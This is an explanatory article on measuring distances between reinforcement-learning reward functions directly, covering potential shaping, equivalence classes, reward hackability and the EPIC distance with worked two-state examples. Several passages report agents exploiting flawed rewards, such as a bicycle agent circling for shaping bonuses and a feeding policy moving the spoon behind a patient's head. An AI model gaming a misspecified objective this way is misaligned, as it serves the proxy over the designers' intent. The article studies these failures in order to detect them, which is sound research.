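# Comparing reward functions directly, without training policies on them

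## Why compare reward functions without training a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward, a number, for each step of the task. The agent gets no other statement of the goal, so a mistake in the reward function tends to cause a mistake in the agent's behaviour. Researchers have usually judged reward functions indirectly, by training an agent on one and observing its behaviour. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing the functions directly, without training an agent. They believed their method was the first to do this quantitatively.

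### The parts of the problem

In the slides on their paper, Gleave and colleagues use the example of a phone app that decides when to send push notifications. The app's *state* at any moment consists of the hour, the number of notifications sent today and the number the user left unopened. Its *action* is to notify or stay silent. The user clicks, replies or does nothing, and a new state follows. The state, the action and the next state make up a *transition*, and the reward function assigns each transition a number. A designer might choose 1 for a click, −0.2 for an ignored notification and 0 for silence.

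A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts these pieces into one model. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. The *return* of a course of events is its discounted sum of rewards:

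G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a click followed by an ignored notification and then another click has a return of 1 − 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.63. Users are unpredictable, so we judge a policy by its expected return, the average over everything that might happen. A reward function's *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

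Suppose the designer wants satisfied users but trains the app on clicks alone. Under the true reward, the best possible policy has an expected return of 10, and the policy trained on clicks has 7. The difference of 3 is the *regret*. Regret is always measured under the true reward, however well the policy does on the reward it was trained on.

### Where reward functions come from

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys where reward functions come from. Many are written by hand. For example, the standard reward for a simulated walking robot combines a bonus for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. When nobody can write the goal as a formula, an algorithm can learn a reward function from data. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain expert demonstrations, though many different rewards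 explain the same demonstrations equally well. In preference learning, people choose the better of two trajectories (recorded sequences of events), and an algorithm fits a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives the preferred one the higher total reward.

Language models now write reward functions too, as program code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop that most such systems share. The model proposes several rewards, the system trains a policy on each and scores the policies, and the model revises its proposals based on the scores.

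### The rollout method and its faults

That loop automates the *rollout method*, which is to train a policy on a reward function, run the policy, and judge the reward function by how the policy behaves. The designer looks for the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)). Here A is the whole training procedure, which turns a reward into a policy, and F is the *fitness*, the designer's own measure of how well the agent did. The designer learns about R only through A, which causes most of the method's problems.

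Training a policy to evaluate each reward function takes a long time. For control tasks in robotics and similar physical systems, *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) estimates that a single evaluation takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. Under the standard protocol of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most searches train 40 policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) covers insulin dosing, pandemic lockdown rules and highway driving, where testing a half-trained policy in the real world would be too dangerous.

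How much time a direct comparison saves depends on the precision needed. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons among five reward functions on a toy task in which an agent moves along a line. Training policies for all five, with three runs each, would have taken a little over four hours. A quick version of their distance measure, EPIC, took 17 seconds, but the high-precision version took almost two hours.

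The rollout method also produces false negatives, in which the reward is right but training fails. The most faithful reward is often the hardest to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which matches the task exactly but gives no guidance to an agent that never happens to succeed. The paper also finds that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward that scores well with one learner may score badly with another. The reason training failed may not matter to a designer who is committed to one learner and needs a reward it can use, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether the reward expresses the right goal.

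False positives are more worrying, because nothing looks wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and more rollouts would show the same thing, because a policy that can always reach A never has to choose between B and C. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. In the notification app, A might be a useful message, B silence and C a pointless message. The app would behave well until it had nothing useful to send, and then it would send pointless messages.

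A change in how the environment responds to actions can reveal the same kind of hidden difference. Gleave and colleagues define two reward functions on a three-by-three grid. Both have the same optimal policies when every move goes where the agent intends, but their optimal policies differ when the floor is slippery. The best route under one of the rewards then becomes a detour with a penalty of 1, because the direct path risks a fall with a penalty of 4.

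Judging a learned reward by a policy's performance can even give different results depending on which policy is used. Gleave and colleagues tested two rewards in a maze, both learned by algorithms that train a reward function and a policy together. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about the same as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward itself. New policies trained from scratch on the same two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards seem to have been reasonable on the transitions the original policies took, but poor on those a new policy encounters during training.

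All of this assumes that the fitness measure F is sound, but it may not be. On a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's reference reward, and that human raters found all nine unnatural. Only two people did the rating, but a scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards also earned about as much reward. Comparing reward functions directly does not avoid this problem, because a distance to a flawed reference reward reflects the reference's flaws.

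### Why a held-out test set is not enough

A learned reward can be checked with less computation by a method common in machine learning, which is to set aside some of the human judgements and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this check can be badly misleading. They trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic preferences in each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on those reward models.

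| Task | Agreement with held-out preferences | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training does not explain the gap, because the optimiser found a policy that scores well on the learned reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave that policy an average score of 277, but gave the far better policy trained on the true reward only 124.

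In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. From that side, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together, and the model learned to rely on the signed difference. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again while the signed difference keeps falling, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. The test set contained almost no such trajectories, so testing on it could not reveal the error.

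*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only show that a reward function is accurate on the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward moves the agent away from that distribution. More test data of the same kind will not help much. A later section covers a proof that a reward function with low test error can still lead to high regret.

### What a direct comparison should offer

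Skalse and colleagues explain why we can't compare two reward functions simply by subtracting one from the other and measuring the size of the difference. Multiplying every reward by a thousand creates an enormous numerical difference but leaves the policy ordering unchanged. A reward function scaled almost to zero is numerically very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

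Gleave and colleagues list five properties that a better measure should have.

- It should be a *pseudometric*. The distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance from R₁ to R₂ equals the distance from R₂ to R₁, and going by way of a third reward is never shorter than going directly. An ordinary metric would also forbid zero distance between two different objects, which is unwanted here because different reward functions can ask for the same behaviour.
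- It should be *invariant* to changes that leave the optimal policies alone: multiplication by a positive number, and potential shaping, which moves reward around in time.
- It should be *efficient*, meaning that a cheap approximation comes close to the exact value.
- It should be *robust* to the choice of coverage distribution, the collection of transitions on which one compares the two functions.
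- It should be *predictive*: rewards that are close together should lead to trained policies that perform alike.

The triangle inequality helps when the true reward is expensive to evaluate, as when each value requires a human judgement. A benchmark's builders can pay once for a proxy within a distance ε of the true reward, and anyone can then measure a new reward against the proxy. The new reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the proxy.

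"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" reports that the EPIC distance has all five properties and that each of two simpler alternatives lacks at least two. But two of the properties, invariance and predictiveness, are in tension. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can make a task far easier or harder to learn. A measure that is invariant to shaping therefore can't tell a designer which of two equivalent rewards will train faster. It can predict what a successful learner would do, but not whether a given learner will succeed.

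Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for robustness also has a limit, because any method that treats the reward function as a black box, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions on which someone evaluated it. But direct comparison lets the evaluator choose those transitions, including ones that a trained policy would never visit. In the case of A, B and C, the evaluator can look up the rewards for B and C.

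### Three uses

Direct comparison is easiest in a benchmark, where the researcher knows the true reward, hides it from the learning algorithm and then measures how close the learned reward is to it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two reward functions rank a set of trajectories. The paper's new method scored higher than its best rival on two simulated tasks (0.72 against 0.65 and 0.63 against 0.35) and lower on a third (0.60 against 0.88). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute the same score on 500 trajectories that they saved while training a policy on the true reward. This still requires some training, but the trajectories from one policy can be used to evaluate every candidate reward function.

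Outside benchmarks, we rarely have a true reward to compare with. We can still compare the candidates with each other, and Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models from different methods or data sets. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, since several methods reached similar answers, and that we can learn something about the rest of a cluster by studying one member closely. The first argument depends on how independent the methods are, because several algorithms that all learned from spoons approaching the front of the face could easily agree on the same wrong reward.

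A designer can also screen candidate reward functions before training policies on them. CARD, one of the systems covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward scores the successful ones above the failures. If it does not, CARD skips the training. Another system, built for the racing game Gran Turismo, trains policies only on the candidates that agree best with the preferences it has already collected. Both checks need earlier results, so they are of little use in the first round.

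The evidence so far suggests that distance to a known good reward is a poor way to screen candidate rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between the best reward of each search round and the benchmark's reference reward on two sets of simulated robot tasks. The machine-written rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones were, but among the machine-written rewards, distance had almost no correlation with the trained policies' scores (rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08). Discarding the more distant candidates in those searches would have worked about as well as discarding candidates at random.

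## When do two different reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Before measuring how far apart two reward functions are, we need to know which differences between them affect behaviour. A two-state task is enough to show the problem.

### A two-state example

An agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its actions always work. The discount factor is 0.5. Only four transitions can happen, and three reward functions give them these values:

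| Transition | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A (stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B (move) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B to A (move) | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| B to B (stay) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the true reward is R1, which gives 1 for every step that ends in B. R3 gives 1 for every move, and R2 has no obvious meaning. The ordinary (L2) distance between two rewards is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This distance is √(0² + 3² + 4² + 1²), or 5.10, from R1 to R2 but only 1.41 from R1 to R3, so by this measure R3 is a much better substitute for R1.

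The returns support the opposite conclusion. The four deterministic policies produce only three different trajectories, because an agent that never leaves A never has to choose an action in B.

| Behaviour | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Return under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and remain there | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Go back and forth | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |

An agent that goes back and forth collects R1's reward on every other step, which gives a return of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1.33. The returns under R2 are exactly double those under R1, so the two reward functions rank the behaviours identically. Under R3, going back and forth has the highest return. An agent trained on R3 therefore goes back and forth and earns 1.33 under R1, where the best possible return is 2, so its regret is 0.67.

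### Scaling and potential shaping

R2 comes from R1 in two steps. The first doubles every reward, which doubles every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The second step is *potential shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Every transition then gains the discounted potential of the next state and loses the potential of the current one:

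R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For R2, the potential is 0 at A and 4 at B. Moving from A to B adds 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 to the doubled reward of 2, which makes 4. Moving back adds −4 to a reward of 0, which makes −4. Staying in B adds 2 − 4 = −2 to a reward of 2, which makes 0.

Shaping has no effect on the ranking because the added terms cancel along any course of events. Over the first three steps they add up to

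[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. This is called a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. In the example, that shift is zero because the starting state A has a potential of 0.

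*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) traces the name "potential shaping" to physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends only on the heights of the start and finish, not on the path between them, and the shaping terms behave the same way.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also a form of shaping. Gleave and colleagues note that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state has this effect. With γ = 0.5, for example, a potential of −2 in every state adds 1 to the reward at each step. This holds only if the task never ends. In a game that can end, a bonus of 1 per step gives the agent a reason to prolong the game.

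Designers add rewards like these to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but the wrong kind can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does better by repeating the two steps for ever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes two researchers who saw this happen in 1998, when their agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Potentials that rise by 3 with each state towards the goal remove the problem, because each step back then loses the 3 points that the step forward gained.

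Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping terms are the only terms that can be added to a reward function with a guarantee of preserving the optimal policies, whatever the original reward function and environment. The *environment* here is everything in an MDP except the reward function.

- If the added term is potential shaping, the optimal policies stay the same in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.
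- If the added term is anything else, then for some reward function and some transition probabilities it changes the optimal policies.

The converse holds because a term that is not potential shaping must add up to different totals along at least two courses of events with the same start. In an environment where the agent must choose between these two, if the reward function slightly favours the one where the term's total is lower, adding the term reverses the choice.

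The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that even teleporting across a maze might be possible. Designers usually know more than that, but Jenner and colleagues showed that potential shaping is often still the only addition that is always safe. They proved the converse under a weaker condition: wherever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them. A grid world whose walls are in unknown places meets this condition.

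Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates.

### Next-state redistribution

When the transition probabilities are fixed, the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can also change without affecting which behaviour is best, as long as the action's expected reward in each state stays the same. Suppose that in some state of the notification app from the previous section, the user clicks on a notification with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores it. The designer's rewards of 1 for a click and −0.2 for an ignored notification give an expected reward of 0.1, as do rewards of 0.4 and 0, or 14.8 and −4.8. A policy's expected return depends only on the expected reward of each state and action,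 so all three versions rank policies identically.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced this as S′-redistribution, or *next-state redistribution*. It covers any change that preserves the expected reward

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summed over next states s′,

for every state s and action a. A transition that never happens has no weight in the sum, so its reward can take any value. In the two-state example, an agent that chooses to stay in A never ends up in B. R1 could give that event a reward of 100 and nothing would change.

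The rewards stop being equivalent when the probabilities change. If a new group of users clicks half the time, the three versions of the app's reward give expected rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 5. If an agent that tries to stay in A slips into B one time in ten, the optimal policy for the version of R1 with the reward of 100 becomes waiting in A for a slip, then returning to A to wait for another.

Skalse and colleagues proved that redistributing reward among next states can give each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between training and deployment any expected reward in deployment, without changing any expected reward in training. This is possible because each pair has only two expected values to match, one for each set of probabilities, and at least two next-state rewards to adjust. Data that cannot distinguish between redistributed rewards therefore guarantee nothing about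 a new environment. However, the theorem does not show that learning algorithms tend to arrive at rewards as odd as 14.8 and −4.8. It also applies only to rewards that depend on the next state, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

### Three kinds of equivalence

"The same behaviour" can mean three different things, and each allows different changes to the reward.

Two reward functions have **the same optimal policies in every environment**, whatever the transition probabilities and starting state, if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. R1 and R2 are equivalent in this sense. Gleave and colleagues based the EPIC distance on this equivalence because they wanted to compare rewards without knowing where an agent would use them.

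**The same ordering of all policies in one environment.** *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution, applied in any order, can turn one into the other. R1 and its version with the reward of 100 meet this condition in the original environment but not in the slippery one. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues, which a later section explains, are based on this theorem.

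Each action in the example has only one possible outcome, so redistribution cannot change the four rewards in the table. R1 and R3 therefore meet the condition only if R3 equals c times R1 plus shaping, for some positive c.

- Staying in A gives 0 = −0.5Φ(A), so Φ(A) = 0.
- Staying in B gives 0 = c − 0.5Φ(B), so Φ(B) = 2c.
- Moving from A to B gives 1 = c + 0.5 × 2c, so c = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 1.

Moving from B to A would then have a reward of −1, but R3 gives it 1. No choice of scale and potentials works, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

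**The same optimal policies in one environment.** This is the loosest of the three. A reward function that gives 1 for staying in B, −1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else has the same best policy as R1, which is to move to B and remain there. But remaining in A now has a return of 0 and going back and forth has −0.67, so remaining in A ranks higher, whereas under R1 it ranked lower.

The 2022 paper on invariance gives the exact condition here too. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if one can assign each state a number ψ(s) such that, for every state and action,

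Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R. The numbers ψ(s) are the best returns attainable from each state under the new reward. The condition ties down the rewards of optimal actions but lets those of all other actions fall as low as one likes.

This loosest kind of equivalence would be enough if training always found an optimal policy. In practice, training often stops short of the optimum, so the result also depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies. A learner that had found only two policies, staying in A and going back and forth, would choose to stay in A under the new reward and earn 0 under R1 instead of 1.33. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

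### Which differences matter for which use

Two reward functions can be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another. The invariance paper works out which reward functions are interchangeable for many of the things one might compute from a reward function or observe in order to learn one. Some of its results follow.

| What one computes or observes | Changes to the reward that make no difference to it |
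|---|---|
| Expected return after each possible first action (the Q-function) | Next-state redistribution |
| Behaviour of an expert who makes random mistakes, fewer when they cost more | Next-state redistribution and shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that meets the condition on ψ above |
| Noisy comparisons between clips of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
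| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The same changes, and positive scaling |

The table's right-hand column lists what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward, however much data an algorithm learns from. It also lists the errors in a reward that do no harm when a designer uses the reward to compute something. A data source is good enough for a use when every change to the reward that the data leave undetermined is harmless to that use.

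The row on clips matters because preference learning often relies on short clips. Shaping changes a clip's total by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and in a short clip the first term does not vanish. For example, a one-step clip of the agent staying in B and one of it moving from A to B both score 1 under R1, but they score 0 and 4 under R2. R1 and R2 therefore predict different human choices between these clips, even though they are equivalent for training a policy.

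Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. The standard model assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is, whereas perfect choices show only the order. The order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, since knowing that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z does not settle whether Y for certain is better than an even chance of X or Z. This advantage depends on having unlimited data and on people making exactly the mistakes the model assumes, which they are unlikely to do.

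Almost every data source that Skalse and colleagues considered, with the notable exception of noiseless comparisons, is good enough if the aim is only to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. The redistribution result shows how much this depends on the environment staying the same.

### The geometry of visit frequencies

All of these results become easier to see in a picture. For each policy, count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and discount later visits in the same way as later rewards. The policy's expected return is then a weighted sum:

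expected return = Σ R(s, a) × (discounted visits to s, a), summed over all states and actions,

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The environment and the policy determine the visit frequencies, and the reward function supplies the weights.

Each policy thus becomes a point in space, with one coordinate for every pair of state and action. The points for all policies, including random ones, fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners like a triangle or a cube. Deterministic policies lie at the corners. The two-state example has four pairs of state and action, but the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there, so two of the four frequencies determine the rest. Let u be the discounted number of moves from A to B, and v the discounted number of moves back. The polytope is then a triangle with these corners:

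- (0, 0) for remaining in A
- (1, 0) for moving to B and remaining there
- (1.33, 0.67) for going back and forth

In these coordinates, the expected return is 2u − 2v under R1, 4u − 4v under R2 and u + v under R3. Under each reward function, the return rises fastest in one direction across the triangle, and an optimal policy lies as far as possible in that direction. R1 and R2 have the same direction, although the return rises twice as steeply under R2. The direction of R3 is at right angles to theirs.

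The picture also shows why ordinary distance failed. The triangle is a flat sheet in four-dimensional space. Shaping changes a reward only at right angles to the sheet, so it cannot affect how the reward ranks points on the sheet. Most of the distance of 5.10 between R1 and R2 lies in that irrelevant direction. Canonicalisation, the first step of the EPIC distance in the next section, removes this part of the difference.

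Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied almost the same task, but with a random starting state, so that the four deterministic policies are four distinct points. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, but they found by computation that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. As the reward's direction turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when the direction is at right angles to a line joining two of the points. There are six such lines, and the direction is at right angles to each of them twice, which gives 12 rankings.

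### Reward pairs that never disagree

A designer might settle for less than equivalence, such as a simpler reward that ignores some distinctions the true reward makes but never reverses one. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. R1 and R3 are hackable because they rank remaining in B and going back and forth in opposite orders. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward gives all policies the same expected return, because that reward never ranks one policy above another.

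A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two never rank any two policies in opposite orders. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two reward functions are equivalent or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

The triangle shows why. Each reward defines a line through any policy in the interior, joining the policies that have the same return as that one. If the two lines cross, they form four wedges around the policy. In one wedge, return is higher under the first reward and lower under the second, so the rewards disagree about whether a small step into it is an improvement. If the lines coincide, the returns increase either in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them rank policies in opposite orders. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return,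 because it doesn't define a line.

The argument needs only a small region of the polytope, so it still applies if we consider only policies within some margin of the optimum, or only nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result by a more general method, using the gradients of the two returns, which are the directions in which each return increases fastest as the policy changes. That proof does not require returns to be weighted sums of visits, so it also covers an agent that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of its environment.

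With a finite set of policies there are gaps between the points, and a simplified reward can avoid reversing the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a reward that leaves out the kitchen never reverses the true ranking. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Treating all rooms as equal is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

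Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, there is a simpler or finer reward that is unhackable with respect to the original, but neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails when the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. Along a line, each reward's return can only steadily rise, steadily fall or stay constant, so two rewards that both distinguish between the policies must rank them in either the same order or exactly the reverse order.

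The two-state example shows that such agreement can fail once random policies are included. A simpler reward gives −1 for every step the agent stays in A and 0 for everything else. Remaining in A for ever has a return of −2 and the other two behaviours have 0, so this reward never reverses R1's ranking of the deterministic policies. However, the two rewards disagree about a random policy that leaves A nine times out of ten and then remains in B. Its expected return under R1 is 1.89, above the 1.33 for going back and forth, but under the simpler reward it is −0.11, below the 0 for going back and forth.

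Almost any reward learned from data will fail this test against the true reward, because a single disagreement is enough to fail. Failing is only weak evidence of danger, since the difference in return may be tiny or training may never find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. One relaxation they propose is to ignore disagreements in which the true returns differ by less than some threshold.

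## How does the EPIC distance compare two reward functions?

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far apart two reward functions are, whereas hackability is a yes-or-no test. To compute it, Gleave and colleagues first remove potential shaping from both rewards, then measure the correlation between what remains, which also removes differences of scale. They leave next-state redistribution in place because it is harmless only in a known environment.

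### Removing the shaping

*Canonicalisation* replaces a reward function with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping. It requires a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. For each state s, let M(s) be the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are independent draws from these distributions. Let m be the average of M(s) over all states. The canonical form of R is then

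C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ. Every reward for leaving s then contains −Φ(s), and so does the average M(s), so subtracting M(s) cancels it. The reward also contains γΦ(s′), and adding γM(s′) cancels this because γM(s′) contains −γΦ(s′). Only an average of the potential remains, and it is the same for every transition. The last term cancels this average, along with any constant added to the reward.

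The three added terms are a form of potential shaping, so the canonical form ranks policies exactly as R does. Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical form in their slides as the version of R in which the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

In the two-state example from the previous section, rewards depend only on where a step starts and ends, and γ is 0.5. With uniform distributions, R1 has M(A) = M(B) = m = 0.5. Its reward of 1 for moving from A to B becomes 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. R2 has M(A) = 2, M(B) = −2 and m = 0, so its reward of 4 for the same move becomes 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The full results are:

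| Transition | C(R1) | C(R2) | C(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The canonical form of R2 is exactly twice that of R1.

Jenner and colleagues use a different standard representative, the one with zero divergence, a quantity they adapt from vector calculus. EPIC's canonicalisation removes the shaping with any choice of distributions, but Gleave and colleagues recommend broad ones so that no single transition has much influence on the result. For example, with uniform distributions over 100 states and 4 actions, changing the reward of one transition by 1 changes the terms that canonicalisation adds by at most about 0.0025.

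The averages pair states with next states at random, so they include transitions that can't happen, such as a jump across a maze. Gleave and colleagues do this on purpose, since a transition impossible in training may become possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be badly wrong on such transitions, a problem the next section covers.

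### Measuring the correlation

The second step compares the two canonical forms on transitions drawn from the coverage distribution. If ρ is the correlation between them, the *Pearson distance* is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation does not change when we multiply one set of numbers by a positive constant, so R1 and R2 have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. C(R1) and C(R3) agree on the two transitions out of A and have opposite signs on the two out of B. Under uniform coverage the two pairs cancel, so the correlation is 0 and the distance is √0.5, or 0.71. R1 and its negative have a distance of 1.

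Unrelated rewards therefore have a distance of about 0.71. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and a distance of 0.1 to a correlation of 0.98. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, random rewards had typical distances of 0.65 and 0.74 from the reference rewards on two sets of robot tasks.

Geometrically, we can treat each canonical form as an arrow scaled to length 1. EPIC is then half the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows. The arrows for R1 and R2 coincide, and the arrow for R3 is at right angles to them.

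The EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution. If we keep the canonical forms above but draw 80% of the transitions from those that start in A, the distance between R1 and R3 falls from 0.71 to 0.45. If every transition starts in A, the distance falls to 0, and the two rewards look equivalent even though an agent trained on R3 would go back and forth forever.

### Estimating the distance from samples

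The EPIC distance can be calculated exactly for small tasks. For larger ones, Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and another batch of states and actions. For each transition in the first batch, they estimate M(s) and M(s′) by averaging the reward over the second batch. They leave out the constant m because it does not affect the correlation, and then compute the Pearson distance.

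The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes. Two batches of 4,096 need about 17 million evaluations, and two batches of 32,768 need about a billion. Training one policy in the same experiments took a million time steps, with one evaluation each. EPIC therefore needs much less simulation than training a policy but can need far more reward evaluations. The extra evaluations matter little when the reward is a short formula, but they could make EPIC slow when the reward is a large neural network. The slides suggest increasing the number of samples until the confidence interval is small enough.

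### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Take two rewards R_A and R_B in a task with finitely many states and actions. If an agent follows a policy that is optimal for R_B, its regret under R_A is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of R_A's rewards, a measure of their typical size. K depends on how well the coverage distribution represents what optimal policies do. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's coverage probability must be at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward takes that transition at that step. If an optimal policy is certain to take some transition at some step, and 1% of the coverage falls on that transition, K must be at least 100. If the coverage leaves that transition out, no K is large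 enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The proof has four steps, which together produce the factor of 16:

1. After scaling both canonical rewards to length 1, their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is at most 2D.
2. An optimal policy takes each transition at most K times as often as it appears in the coverage. Its returns under the two scaled rewards therefore differ by at most 2KD at each step, or 2KD/(1 − γ) in total.
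3. Replacing one optimal policy with the other can lose at most twice this amount.
4. Returning to the original scale multiplies the loss by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R_A‖.

In the two-state example, each transition has a coverage probability of 1/4 and an optimal policy may take one with certainty, so K is 4. For R1 and R3, the bound on regret is 64. The actual regret is 0.67, and no policy can have a regret above 2, so the bound is uninformative here. It would be informative only at distances below about 0.02. In larger tasks the constants are usually much larger. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 100, and under uniform coverage K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

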